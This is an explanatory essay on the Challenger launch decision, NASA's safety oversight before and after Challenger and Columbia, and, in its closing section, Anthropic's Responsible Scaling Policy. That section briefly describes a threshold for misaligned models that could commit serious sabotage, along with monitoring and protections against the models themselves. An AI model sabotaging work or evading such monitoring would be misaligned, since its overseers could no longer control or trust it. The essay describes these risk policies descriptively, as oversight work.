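At 5:45 p.m. Thiokol told Marshall's managers that NASA should wait until noon or the afternoon. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle projects office, understood this as a recommendation to delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions. Lovingood advised Reinartz to include William Lucas, the director of Marshall, in the next call and to warn Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager in Houston. At about 6:30 Lovingood rang Reinartz again and said they should not launch if Thiokol persisted. Reinartz and Lawrence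 Mulloy, the booster manager, then visited Lucas at his motel and described Thiokol's concern. Reinartz did not recall passing on Lovingood's advice, and told the commission that he had decided on his own not to involve Aldrich.

### The engineers' case and Marshall's reply

The main teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. and linked 34 people in Utah, Huntsville and Florida, none of them from NASA's safety offices. Boisjoly argued that cold could delay the primary O-ring's seal until the secondary could no longer take over. According to Thiokol's tests, the secondary would very probably seal a leak during the first 170 milliseconds after ignition. That became less likely between 170 and 330 milliseconds, and after 330 the joint had usually opened too far. Cold would slow the primary by hardening the rubber and thickening the grease around it. Boisjoly compared cold rubber to a brick being shoved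 into a crack, and warm rubber to a sponge.

Boisjoly's main evidence was flight 51-C, which had flown with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C). Inspectors had found jet-black grease between the O-rings of two joints, a sign that a lot of hot gas had got past the primary O-ring. Someone on the line objected that gas had also got past a primary O-ring on 61-A, at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the damage on 51-C was much worse. Asked to put a number on the effect of cold, he said he could not, though he had been trying since October to get better data on how fast cold rubber springs back.

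Lund then presented the recommendation not to launch unless the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer, a limit taken from the coldest flight so far. The engineers had good reason to fear the cold, but their limit was easy to attack. No calculation showed that 53°F was safe, and that flight had the worst blow-by on record. Lund's chart also listed test motors that Thiokol had fired at 47°F to 52°F without any blow-by.

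Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, for his recommendation. Kilminster said he could not recommend launching. Mulloy answered that the data did not change the accepted reasons for flying with the joint. George Hardy, by then deputy director of science and engineering at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

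At some point that evening, Mulloy also complained that Thiokol's limit might keep the shuttle on the ground until April. He told the commission that the best-known version of the remark had been taken out of context, and that he had been objecting to a new launch rule "on the eve of launch" after 24 flights without one. Even on his account, the remark is the closest thing to direct evidence that the schedule was part of the argument. Waiting for the afternoon would have delayed the launch by a few hours, but a permanent limit of 53°F could have prevented many winter launches.

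### Thiokol's half-hour off the line

Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer privately, but Thiokol stayed off the line for about half an hour. Just before the break, McDonald, who was in Florida, asked Kilminster to consider Hardy's point that the secondary O-ring would be in position to seal. Hardy took this as support for launching. But McDonald spent the break arguing for a delay, and only Mulloy, Reinartz and two others in the room at Kennedy could hear him.

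In Utah, Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, said they had to make a management decision. He was impressed by a test in which an O-ring still sealed with 0.125 inches cut out of it, more than three times the erosion on 51-C. Arnold Thompson, who supervised the design of the motor cases, walked up to the managers and sketched the joint for them. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Each stopped when he saw he was not getting through. About ten engineers were in the room. Boisjoly testified that none of them spoke in favour of launching, but that only he and Thompson kept vigorously opposing it.

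Four executives then made the decision. McDonald had wanted one of them, Lund, there to keep the decision with the engineers. Lund was reluctant, so Mason asked him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund voted with management.

At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out Thiokol's new position, which he later faxed. He conceded that the O-rings would be 20 degrees colder than on flight 51-C, that they would be harder and slower to seat, and that more gas might get past the primary O-ring. But he called the temperature data inconclusive and wrote that the secondary would seal if the primary did not. So his case for launching depended on a backup that NASA had formally stopped counting on in 1982. Reinartz asked if anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

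### What did not reach the launch decision-makers

McDonald tried once more after the call to stop the launch. He gave Mulloy and Reinartz three reasons to cancel: the cold O-rings, ice on the launch pad, and high seas that were driving back the ships sent to recover the boosters. He said he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry if anything went wrong. They replied that it was not his concern and that they would pass on his points in an advisory capacity.

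They relayed two of the three concerns to Aldrich. When they telephoned him at about 11:30 p.m., they briefly discussed the ice and warned him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in the rough sea, but neither man mentioned the O-rings.

Mulloy defended this by saying that no launch rule covered the temperature of the joint, so nobody had broken one, and that his level of management had settled the matter. Aldrich disagreed, saying the programme required project managers to report critical problems to him and, through him, to headquarters. Lucas heard about the argument at 5 a.m. and saw Kilminster's fax, but he was outside the launch decision chain and told nobody in it. Aldrich, Jesse Moore at headquarters, the launch director Gene Thomas and the director of Kennedy Space Center all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said he was sure he would have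 stopped the launch, but he said this after the accident, with the benefit of hindsight.

On the morning of the launch, a member of the ice inspection team pointed an infrared thermometer at the boosters and read about 25°F on the left one and about 8°F near the bottom of the right one, where the joint later failed. The team did not report the readings because no launch rule covered surface temperature.

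### Who had to prove what

Before a normal launch, Thiokol had to persuade NASA that its motor was ready. Lund told the commission that on 27 January "the roles kind of switched" and that he had not noticed at the time. Thiokol's managers looked for proof that the motor would fail and could not find any. Richard Feynman, questioning Boisjoly, explained that such proof was impossible because five of Challenger's six field joints held, so a proof that cold makes a joint fail would have been wrong about those five.

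Thiokol's managers called the evidence inconclusive, and Boisjoly admitted that he could not quantify his worry. Inconclusive evidence stops a launch if the contractor has to show that the flight is safe, but not if it has to show that the flight is dangerous, so the decision could change without anyone misreading the data.

Mulloy's position was partly reasonable. NASA had accepted the joint and flown it 24 times, and an organisation that reopened every settled question before each launch would never fly. But NASA had based that acceptance on flights at 53°F and above. The best cold-weather evidence Mulloy could cite was two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F. When commission member Sally Ride asked whether those tests had used an actual joint, he said no. The coldest test he knew of with putty and O-rings together was at 40°F.

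The burden of proof shifted again the next morning, when NASA and Rockwell, which built the orbiter, discussed the icicles covering the launch tower. They had formed because NASA let water trickle through the pad's pipes overnight to stop them freezing. Rockwell did not know where the ice would go when the engines lit, and its vice president Robert Glaysher told NASA's managers that the company "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". NASA's own engineers calculated that falling ice would miss the orbiter, and Aldrich decided to go ahead. John Peller, Rockwell's head of engineering, later said that NASA normally asked Rockwell to prove that a flight was safe, and that this time Rockwell could not.

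The commission thought Rockwell's advice was too ambiguous to count as a recommendation against launching, and the ice did not cause the accident. The commission still criticised NASA for seeming to require proof that launching was unsafe. The ice discussions involved a different contractor, a different hazard and mostly different managers from the teleconference, so the demand for such proof on the teleconference was probably not peculiar to Mulloy or Marshall.

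### What the temperature record contained

Boisjoly could not quantify the effect of cold, but Thiokol and NASA already had enough data for a rough estimate. Simonoff (1999) lists launch temperatures and damage for 23 of the 24 earlier flights, leaving out the one whose boosters sank. Each flight had six field joints, and the list gives the number of damaged O-rings out of six.

| Temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damage | Damaged O-rings |
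|---|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 | 5 of 24 |
| 66–70°F | 10 | 2 | 2 of 60 |
| 72–81°F | 9 | 1 | 2 of 54 |

On the night of the teleconference, managers compared only the seven flights with O-ring damage and left out the 16 without any. The damaged flights alone can show whether cold makes damage worse once it occurs, but judging whether cold makes damage more likely also requires the undamaged flights. The seven damaged flights had launched at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, and the coldest and the warmest each had two damaged O-rings, so temperature seemed to make no difference. All 16 undamaged flights had launched at 66°F or above.

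It is not clear who left out the undamaged flights. The commission says managers made the comparison without them. *Case study*, a chapter in an online statistics text, says the booster engineers presented a plot that omitted these flights because the engineers thought they contained no information about temperature. Boisjoly's and McDonald's descriptions of the charts in the commission's report do not mention such a plot. Neither Thiokol nor NASA had compared all the flights, and the commission blamed both.

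If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was 35 in 8,855, or about 1 in 250. All four also came after NASA had raised the leak-check pressure, which might have caused the damage instead. But even among the 15 flights from the tenth onwards, all four cold ones had damage and only two of the other eleven did. The chance of that is 1 in 91 if temperature made no difference. Both figures somewhat overstate the evidence, because I chose the 63°F cutoff after seeing the data.

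In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published a full analysis of the 23 flights. One of their models treats each flight as six trials, one per O-ring, in which the chance of damage *p* depends on the temperature *t* through a logistic curve:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bt*

The curve keeps *p* between 0 and 1, and a negative *b* means that damage becomes more likely as the temperature falls. Fitting this model to Simonoff's list gives *a* = 5.085 and *b* = −0.1156, with *t* in degrees Fahrenheit. The estimated chance of damage to any one O-ring is then about 3 per cent at 75°F, 14 per cent at 60°F and 82 per cent at 31°F, the temperature at which Challenger flew. The model therefore predicts damage to about five of the six O-rings on that flight. A second model predicts only whether a flight had any damage.

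Most damaged O-rings still sealed, so Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley then estimated the risk that a joint would fail catastrophically. They put it at 13 per cent or more at 31°F, and at about 2 per cent if NASA had waited for 60°F. These figures are uncertain. No shuttle had flown below 53°F, so the estimate for 31°F assumes the curve keeps its shape for another 22 degrees. The statisticians also knew from the accident which variable to study. But their methods were ordinary. The Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit, which reviewed NASA's handling of risk after the accident, used the same O-rings as its worked example of trend and risk analysis.

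A 13 per cent risk also means that Challenger would probably have survived. Even a perfect analysis on 27 January could not have met the demand for proof that the joint would fail. It could have shown the managers that the risk was perhaps one in eight, when NASA's working engineers put the normal risk of losing a shuttle at about one in 100.

### Was the dissent suppressed?

Managers heard the engineers' case before overruling them, so "suppressed" is the wrong word for most of what happened. Thiokol's engineers presented their charts to senior managers for about two hours, and their vice president endorsed their conclusion. Hardy testified that nobody who wanted to speak was prevented. Boisjoly himself said, "I had my say", and accepted that managers were entitled to hear an engineer and decide otherwise.

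Boisjoly's earlier warnings had also had some effect. In a July 1985 memo to Lund, he called it "a jump ball" whether a field joint would survive erosion like that on 51-B and asked for a task force, which Thiokol then set up. By October he was complaining that management gave the team too little support.

When Thiokol came back on the line after the caucus, Kilminster gave the company's position without saying that Boisjoly and Thompson still objected. Boisjoly, who was in the room, did not say so either. When Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, no one spoke, so people in Huntsville and Florida could take the silence for agreement. Lucas later heard that the position was unanimous. He and Hardy both said they would have opposed the launch had they known how many of Thiokol's engineers were against it. McDonald did object to Mulloy and Reinartz, but they did not pass his objection on.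 Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and managers at both Thiokol and NASA then failed to report that the disagreement continued.

Thiokol retaliated against McDonald and Boisjoly after they told the commission about the teleconference. It moved McDonald out of his job and kept Boisjoly away from NASA during the redesign of the joint. William Rogers, the commission's chairman, criticised the company, and members of Congress threatened its contracts. Thiokol then put McDonald in charge of the redesign, and he stayed with the company until he retired. Some colleagues shunned Boisjoly, who went on sick leave in 1986 and did not return. He became a lecturer on engineering ethics, and in 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him an award for scientific freedom and responsibility. McDonald recovered his position largely because powerful outsiders were watching,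 and few employees who object can count on that.

### Mistake, negligence or misconduct

The commission called the decision-making process seriously flawed. It thought NASA would probably not have launched when it did if the engineers' doubts had been clearly stated in the readiness reviews, and it criticised Marshall's habit of keeping serious problems to itself. The House Committee on Science and Technology agreed that Marshall should have reported the teleconference, and said that Reinartz may have violated NASA policy by not doing so. But it considered poor communication secondary to several years of bad technical decisions by people who had the necessary information. The headquarters briefing of August 1985 supports the House committee's view, since senior officials learned a good deal about the joint that day and kept the shuttle flying. The commission's explanation fits the final night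 better, because Moore knew the forecast but not that Thiokol's engineers had objected to launching in the cold.

Diane Vaughan explains the same night through the norms of NASA's engineering culture. People at Marshall expected a contractor to back its position with numbers and to be consistent with what it had said before. Thiokol's engineers offered an observation they could not quantify and a temperature limit that their own chart undercut. The presentation was weak by the usual standards, and the managers treated it that way. Vaughan rejects the idea that they knowingly gambled with lives to save time, partly because losing a shuttle would delay the programme far more than waiting for warm weather. That argument is not decisive, since someone who thinks a disaster is almost impossible may well gamble to save a day.

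Other writers think Vaughan is too lenient on the managers. The philosopher Robert Allinson argues that the managers knew a failed seal could kill the crew, had no good reason to take the risk, and could have chosen differently, so the launch was an ethical failure. The criminologist Ronald Kramer calls Challenger a "state-corporate crime", meaning serious harm that a government agency and a private company cause together while pursuing their own goals. His category includes acts that no court has punished, and nobody faced criminal charges over Challenger.

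The evidence for a conscious gamble is weak. Mulloy and Hardy argued their case in front of more than 30 people, and Hardy said openly that he would not overrule Thiokol. Negligence is easier to support, because it requires only that someone failed to take reasonable care. Reinartz's own deputy advised him to warn Aldrich, and he did not. Vaughan's account can explain why that decision seemed normal to him, but it does not show that the decision was reasonable.

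The explanations lead to different remedies:

| Explanation | What would help prevent another such launch |
|---|---|
| Rogers Commission: warnings did not reach the top | Rules that send every serious objection and waiver to the people who decide |
| House committee: poor engineering judgement under pressure | A realistic flight rate, stronger technical staff, and contracts that reward safety |
| Vaughan: a mistake made by following normal practice | Reviewers from outside the group's culture, and a way to act on warnings that nobody can yet quantify |
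| Allinson: an ethical failure | Managers who answer personally for the risks they impose on others |
| Kramer: harm produced by an agency and its contractor together | Outside control over both, with legal penalties |

Some of these remedies work against each other. Penalties might deter a manager from withholding a warning, but they also give people a reason to hide their own mistakes. If Vaughan is right, replacing Mulloy and Reinartz would have changed little, because their successors would have learned the same habits. The commission's remedy requires the least change. On the night of 27 January, Mulloy and Reinartz would have had to add only one sentence to a telephone call they were already making to Aldrich.

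## NASA's safety offices and advisory panel, before Challenger and after

NASA employed safety staff to catch problems that project managers missed or did not report. After many hours of testimony, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident noticed that no witness had mentioned these staff, and it titled its chapter on the safety offices *The Silent Safety Program*. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference of 27 January, and none sat on the Mission Management Team that made the decisions during the countdown.

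### Checkers who reported to the people they checked

NASA divided its safety checks among three groups. Safety staff looked for hazards, reliability staff worked out which parts could fail and what the effects would be, and quality assurance staff checked that hardware met its specification. The agency was well regarded for this work. According to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), other industries had borrowed many of the methods that NASA and the military developed, but none had matched them, and the loss of Challenger surprised safety professionals.

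By 1986 the offices no longer deserved that reputation.

| Place | Whom the safety staff answered to | What the commission found |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | The chief engineer | A staff of 20, of whom one gave 25 per cent of his time to the shuttle and another 10 per cent |
| Johnson | Their own safety directorate | Many engineers, but without the expertise they needed on Marshall's hardware |
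| Kennedy | Mostly the supervisors who prepared the shuttle for flight | No independence from that work |
| Marshall | The director of science and engineering, who oversaw development of the hardware | No independence, and a shrinking staff |

The two part-time staff at headquarters together made up about a third of one full-time post. At Marshall, Wiley Bunn's reliability and quality office was part of a directorate whose deputy head, George Hardy, had managed the booster project. Bunn's staff would have had to challenge their own superiors first if they had wanted to object to the O-rings.

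NASA let these offices shrink, apparently because it thought it needed them less. Once it had declared the shuttle operational, managers expected routine flights to need less checking. But the number of flights kept rising, and with it the number of anomalies to follow up.

A rule change in March 1983 also cut off much of the information. Level III managers now had to report to Level II only problems with parts that several projects shared, or with the places where one project's hardware connected to another's. Martin Raines, the director of safety, reliability and quality assurance at Johnson, submitted the change. He said after the accident that the old requirements had not been productive for an operational shuttle. In 1984 and 1985 Marshall sent only one copy of its monthly problem list to Johnson, which went to an engineer in flight control. Neither Raines's directorate nor the shuttle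 programme manager received it.

Level II might still have learned of O-ring damage through a separate procedure for anomalies in flight. But the 1981 letter introducing it included a sample form marked "Flight Test", so managers could easily think the procedure covered only the first four missions, which were test flights. The commission found little agreement inside NASA about which of many documents applied to a given problem. The system was also slow. Mission 61-C landed with a serious wheel brake failure ten days before Challenger's launch, but Challenger's crew did not know about it when they took off. They were due to make the first landing at Kennedy since similar trouble had stopped landings there in April 1985.

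NASA had also let its Space Shuttle Crew Safety Panel lapse. The panel's engineers, managers and astronauts looked for hazards to crews and advised the programme on them. Ten of its 14 members came from Johnson and only one from Marshall. It met 24 times between 1974 and 1978, and had effectively stopped working by 1980. When its chairman retired the next year, NASA merged it with a subpanel that took over neither its members nor its functions. NASA had always meant the panel to last only through development and test flights, so its end was another result of calling the shuttle operational.

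The commission thought that an effective safety organisation could have prevented the accident. This is plausible with regard to the flight record, since Bunn's office already had the O-ring data and needed only to assemble it. It is less clear that a safety engineer on the teleconference would have changed anything, since the safety staff present at meetings before NASA lost Columbia said very little.

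### The advisory panel

Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three astronauts in an Apollo capsule during a ground test on 27 January 1967. By law, the panel could have up to nine members, no more than four of them from NASA. NASA's chief engineer was an ex officio member, and the panel's support staff were full-time NASA employees. In practice, the panel was more independent than the law required. It described its members as coming from outside NASA, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which investigated the loss of the second shuttle, noted that few NASA employees had served on the panel in recent years.

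The advisory panel had weak powers and could not stop a launch. The law required it to review the safety studies and operations plans "referred to it", to report on them, and to advise NASA's administrator about hazards and safety standards.

The panel began reviewing the shuttle in 1971. In its 1974 report, it explained that examining programmes and their management broadly gave it more confidence than examining safety alone. After the first flight, it studied a lighter external tank, the Centaur stage, spare parts, landing gear, tyres, brakes, the nozzles of the booster motors and a new type of motor case. The commission found no sign that the panel had examined the design of the booster joints or their problems in flight. The panel had come close when it studied the nozzles, but nine part-time advisers could not inspect everything, and the commission did not blame them for missing the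 joint.

In a 1985 report, the panel correctly warned NASA that the shuttle was not operational and that the agency should stop treating it as if it were, as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board later recalled. NASA ignored the warning and went on to plan 15 flights for 1986. The panel missed the flaw that destroyed Challenger, and it could not get NASA to act on the mistaken assumption behind the flight rate.

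### Autonomy and mutual dependence

In 1990, Diane Vaughan proposed an explanation for both kinds of failure. She treated the safety offices, the crew panel and the advisory panel as regulators of NASA, and compared them to government agencies that regulate companies. She argued that two features of their relationship with NASA weakened them.

Autonomy was one obstacle to oversight. Any organisation does most of its work out of sight of others, and the more technical the work, the harder it is for outsiders to follow. NASA and its contractors formed a large, specialised system, so overseers had trouble discovering, monitoring and investigating hazards.

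Mutual dependence also weakened oversight, because it discouraged each side from hurting the other. The internal safety offices depended on the shuttle programme for money, staff and authority. The advisory panel had no power of its own and needed backing from Congress if NASA ignored it. But Congress had a stake in the shuttle's success, and NASA relied on Congress for funding. An overseer who saw a problem therefore had good reasons to negotiate with NASA and few ways to threaten it.

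Vaughan, in *System Effects*, adds that the internal safety staff could not run their own tests and that the advisory panel inspected too rarely. The staff generally heard of a problem only if NASA's engineers had already judged it serious, so they were least likely to hear about the dangers that the engineers underrated, which were the ones they were supposed to catch.

The theory suggests that reviewers further from the work are freer to object but see fewer problems to raise. This fits the advisory panel well but Bunn's office only in part, because his staff already had the O-ring data and did not put it together. Staff cuts seem a simpler explanation for that. The theory also does little to explain why Mulloy and Hardy, who knew a great deal about the joint, judged the risk acceptable.

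### Two kinds of error, and reviewers who share their data

A reviewer can err by approving an unsafe launch or by stopping a safe one. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, Heimann (1993) built a theory of organisational reliability around both errors and applied it to NASA before and after the accident. He drew on the political scientist Martin Landau's argument that duplication in government can be useful, as a spare part is in a machine.

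A simple calculation shows why both errors matter. Suppose each reviewer misses a dangerous flaw 10 per cent of the time and objects to a safe launch 5 per cent of the time, and that reviewers err independently.

| Arrangement | Chance of approving an unsafe launch | Chance of stopping a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 5% |
| Two reviewers, and both must approve | 1% | 9.75% |
| Two reviewers, and either can approve | 19% | 0.25% |
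| Five reviewers, and all must approve | 0.001% | 22.6% |

Each reviewer with a veto makes unsafe launches less likely but needless delays more likely. An agency that is behind schedule will notice the delays much sooner than the benefit, because each delay costs money immediately and most unsafe launches end well. Managers can therefore weaken the reviews gradually and see only improvements.

The figures for two and five reviewers depend on independence. If the second reviewer relies wholly on the first one's data and analysis, whatever deceives the first will deceive the second, and the chance that both miss the flaw goes back up from 1 per cent to 10 per cent. In between, let *r* be the share of cases in which the second reviewer relies wholly on the first:

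chance that both miss the flaw = 0.10*r* + 0.01(1 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.1, the chance is 1.9 per cent, almost double the figure for full independence. If *r* is 0.5, it is 5.5 per cent.

These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody has measured how often NASA's reviewers missed things, but they fit the flight readiness review fairly well. Formally, a booster problem had to get past the contractor, several boards at Marshall, Level II and Level I. Five independent reviewers would have let through one dangerous flaw in 100,000, which is also the risk that NASA's management claimed for the whole shuttle. But Vaughan points out that the higher levels could challenge only what the booster engineers showed them. They therefore added much less protection than independent reviewers would have.

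### Was NASA captured?

The O-ring history partly meets Carpenter and Moss's strict test for regulatory capture. NASA's own fail-safe rule is a reasonable stand-in for the public interest, and NASA waived that rule for the field joint and then accepted more and more damage.

It is harder to show that the industry intended and caused this shift. Thiokol had a motive and argued for the waiver, but NASA's managers already agreed with most of its case and had their own reasons to keep flying. NASA was the shuttle's customer and operator as well as its reviewer, so grounding the boosters would have halted its own flights. A regulator that does not build or fly anything can usually refuse a permit without harming a programme of its own.

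The night before the launch fits regulatory capture worst, because Thiokol gave way to NASA, whereas a captured regulator would be expected to give way to the company. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described the two as dependent on each other. NASA needed Thiokol's assessment of the risk, while Thiokol needed NASA's goodwill and did not want to be responsible for a delay.

Self-regulation describes NASA's safety offices more accurately than capture does, because the offices belonged to the same agency as the shuttle programme. They did resemble captured regulators in that they depended on the people they checked and served the public badly. James Kwak's idea of cultural capture is closer to what happened at Marshall, where engineers from NASA and Thiokol came to share a view of how much O-ring erosion was acceptable. But there is no good evidence that Thiokol set out to produce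 that view at the public's expense.

In a 1987 article, Romzek and Dubnick offered an explanation that does not depend on capture. They argued that NASA neglected its engineers' professional judgement, which had been its strength in the 1960s, because it was trying to satisfy several other legitimate demands at once. Politicians wanted flights and savings, and NASA's own managers wanted staff to follow procedure.

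Before Challenger, NASA regulated itself and depended on a contractor for much of the information this required. It was therefore not a captured regulator in the strict sense, and limits on lobbying or on officials moving to jobs in industry would have done little about the O-ring problem. Safety staff with their own budget and data, and the power to stop a launch, might have done more.

### The safety office of 1986

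The Rogers Commission recommended that NASA create a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency and a head who would report to the administrator. NASA created a headquarters safety office in July 1986 and abolished the post of chief engineer.

NASA reported considerable progress a year later. It had taken reliability and quality assurance out of the engineering organisations at Marshall and Kennedy, and safety directors there and at Johnson now reported to the heads of their centres. The agency expected its own safety workforce to grow by about 24 per cent in 1987 and 35 per cent in 1988. Astronauts took several safety posts, and one chaired a new flight safety panel. NASA was also setting up a way for employees and contractors to take concerns to an independent agent if their managers did not respond properly.

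The first head of the office, George Rodney, came from Martin Marietta, which built the shuttle's external tank. Few people outside the industry knew enough to do the job, though a critic might see a conflict of interest in his appointment. Rodney promptly ordered studies of in-flight anomalies, overtime and the lack of spare parts, subjects the programme might have preferred to leave alone.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, Rodney's position did not carry the direct authority that the commission had asked for, and safety work across the agency still depended on the programmes and centres for money. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 1990 that NASA still "did not have an independent and effective safety organization". It pointed out that safety offices at the field centres got most of their funds from the activities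 they were supposed to oversee, an arrangement that NASA did not change.

Romzek and Dubnick had doubted from the start that the reforms would help. They thought more hierarchy and procedure would take NASA even further from professional judgement, and were as likely to worsen its problems as to solve them. They were partly right. The reforms made a real gain by moving safety staff out of the engineering line at Marshall, but investigators in 2003 found an agency preoccupied with procedure and the chain of command.

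In the 1990s NASA lost much of what it had gained. Its budget fell, and it cut safety staff again. In 1996 it began to hand most shuttle operations to a single contractor, United Space Alliance. The contractor would oversee production and safety, while NASA would follow the work through reviews and statistics, which it called "insight". NASA gave up tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections. This delegation left it more dependent on a company's judgement than it had been in 1986. The board attributed the change mainly to pressure from the White House and Congress to save money, so it is not good evidence of capture either.

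The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel reviewed these changes as they began and concluded in its *Review of Issues Associated with Safe Operation and Management* (1996) that the streamlining had not inadvertently created unacceptable risks. The panel may have been right at the time, since the effects took years to appear, but its conclusion shows that independent reviewers can also give reassuring answers. By 1999, after several close calls, another review team warned that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify greater risk and that its safety organisation was not independent enough. In July 2002 a task force proposed that each launch should need three "keys", held separately by NASA, the contractor and an independent safety body, but the old arrangement was still in place when Columbia took off six months later.

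### Columbia

About 82 seconds after Columbia launched in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external tank and struck the left wing. The shuttle stayed in orbit for more than two weeks. On 1 February, it disintegrated over Texas on its way to land in Florida, killing all seven people aboard (Vaughan, *NASA Revisited*).

Foam had struck shuttles since the early flights. NASA's original requirements did not allow for it, but crews kept coming home, and managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance issue. After Columbia's launch, engineers asked for pictures of the wing from military cameras. Managers turned the request down and asked them to show a "mandatory need", but the engineers could not show that the wing was in danger without seeing it. As with the O-rings, managers asked for proof of danger and took the lack of proof as a reason to carry on.

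During Columbia's last flight, safety representatives attended the meetings of the team that analysed the debris, the engineers who supported the flight and the managers who ran it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they "simply listened and concurred". Inviting a safety engineer to the Challenger teleconference might therefore have achieved very little.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board attributed the safety staff's silence largely to the way NASA had organised its safety work. Shuttle managers "bought" safety services from NASA's centres, so the programme paid the people who were supposed to question it. The safety staff could not carry out detailed analyses of their own, so in meetings they could either accept the programme's figures or argue against people who nearly always had more information. One division chief at Johnson Space Center advised the shuttle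 programme on safety and also ran the pre-launch safety review for headquarters. The board remarked that NASA expected him to give "an independent assessment of his own activities".

Waivers had also become normal. The shuttle had 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and NASA had granted waivers for more than three-quarters of them (3,233). More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review. Some parts cannot have a backup, so a waiver did not by itself mean that a part was unsafe, but with thousands in force, a manager could hardly tell which ones to worry about.

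The board concluded that NASA had never fixed the organisational causes of the Challenger accident. Vaughan agrees, but this adds little independent support because she worked on the board's staff and the board used her Challenger research to compare the two accidents. The finding about money has stronger support because the General Accounting Office had reached it 13 years earlier, without the hindsight of a second shuttle loss.

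Thiokol's engineers had left a long record of growing alarm about Challenger's O-rings, but the board found no similar record for the foam on Columbia. Challenger's managers overruled a formal recommendation in a single evening, while Columbia's managers had days to request pictures and chose not to. Separate funding and stronger authority might have helped in both cases, but an independent office would have had much more evidence to act on in 1986.

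### An independent technical authority

The board proposed moving certain decisions from the shuttle programme to a technical authority, which would set the engineering standards, decide what counted as an anomaly, verify launch readiness and have the sole power to grant waivers. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also asked NASA to give the headquarters safety office the direct authority that the Rogers Commission had recommended in 1986.

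The model came largely from the US Navy. In its programmes for nuclear propulsion and for certifying submarines against flooding, managers responsible for cost and schedule cannot waive a technical requirement on their own. The nuclear fleet had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The same calculation that put the shuttle's risk at up to 12 per cent per flight after 24 safe missions puts the fleet's risk at no more than about one accident in 1,800 reactor-years. This record is good evidence that the Navy's reactors were safe, but it cannot separate the effect of the independent authority from that of training, design or money.

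The board's other example was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit body that checks rockets for the US Air Force and certifies in writing that they are ready to launch. It has its own laboratories and analysts, so it does not have to accept the manufacturer's figures. The board cited a failure rate of 2.9 per cent for launches with this review and 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. The two groups may have used different rockets and carried different cargo, so the review probably does not explain the whole difference.

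NASA set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center before the board had finished its work, after hearing that the board would recommend a new safety body. The centre re-examines recurring anomalies that engineers have declared harmless. This addressed a real weakness, since nobody had done that for the O-rings or the foam. But when the board's report came out, NASA found that the centre was not what the board wanted, because it could give a second opinion but did not control standards or waivers. NASA then began work on a separate technical authority, despite some internal resistance. Vaughan reports that insiders disagreed with the board about where accountability should lie and found the new structure hard to fit into existing operations.

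NASA also hurried to change its culture. On 16 December 2003 it invited bids for a three-year programme, with proposals due on 6 January, a deadline it later extended by ten days. Vaughan saw this as the same deadline pressure that the board had criticised. The winning firm concentrated on teaching managers to listen and engineers to speak up. Vaughan thought this left out the budgets, schedules and distribution of power that had made people keep quiet.

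The shuttle flew 22 more times before NASA retired it in 2011, and every crew returned safely. This is weak evidence that the new bodies worked, because NASA had lost two shuttles in the previous 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about 68 per cent.

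## Anthropic: a developer that writes, applies and revises its own release rules

After the loss of Columbia, investigators wanted NASA to take control of technical standards and waivers away from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does all of these jobs itself. It wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and judges for itself whether a model has reached one of the policy's thresholds. It has revised the policy eight times, including five between February and July 2026. But it publishes each version with a dated list of changes, so outsiders can see what it promised and when it withdrew a promise.

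### The thresholds and what they trigger

The latest version is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026. It is voluntary and covers only catastrophic risks. For each of four thresholds, Anthropic sets out its own plan and, separately, a more demanding recommendation for the whole industry.

| Threshold | What reaches it | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all developers |
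|---|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | A model that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use one | Keep at least its present protections, such as filters, access controls and security against theft | A strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model makes catastrophe significantly more likely |
| Novel weapons of the same kinds | A model that can replace one of the few hundred experts a well-funded team would otherwise need | Extend those protections to more uses, and brief policymakers | The same argument, but strong enough to cover well-funded attackers |
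| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | A heavily trusted model that could plausibly commit serious sabotage | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that the models will not do so |
| Automated research | A model that can replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly owes much to automation | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, tests of the models' aims, and externally reviewed reports | A strong argument covering state-backed thieves, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and the models themselves |

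A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic calls its current protections ASL-3, for the third of its "AI Safety Levels".

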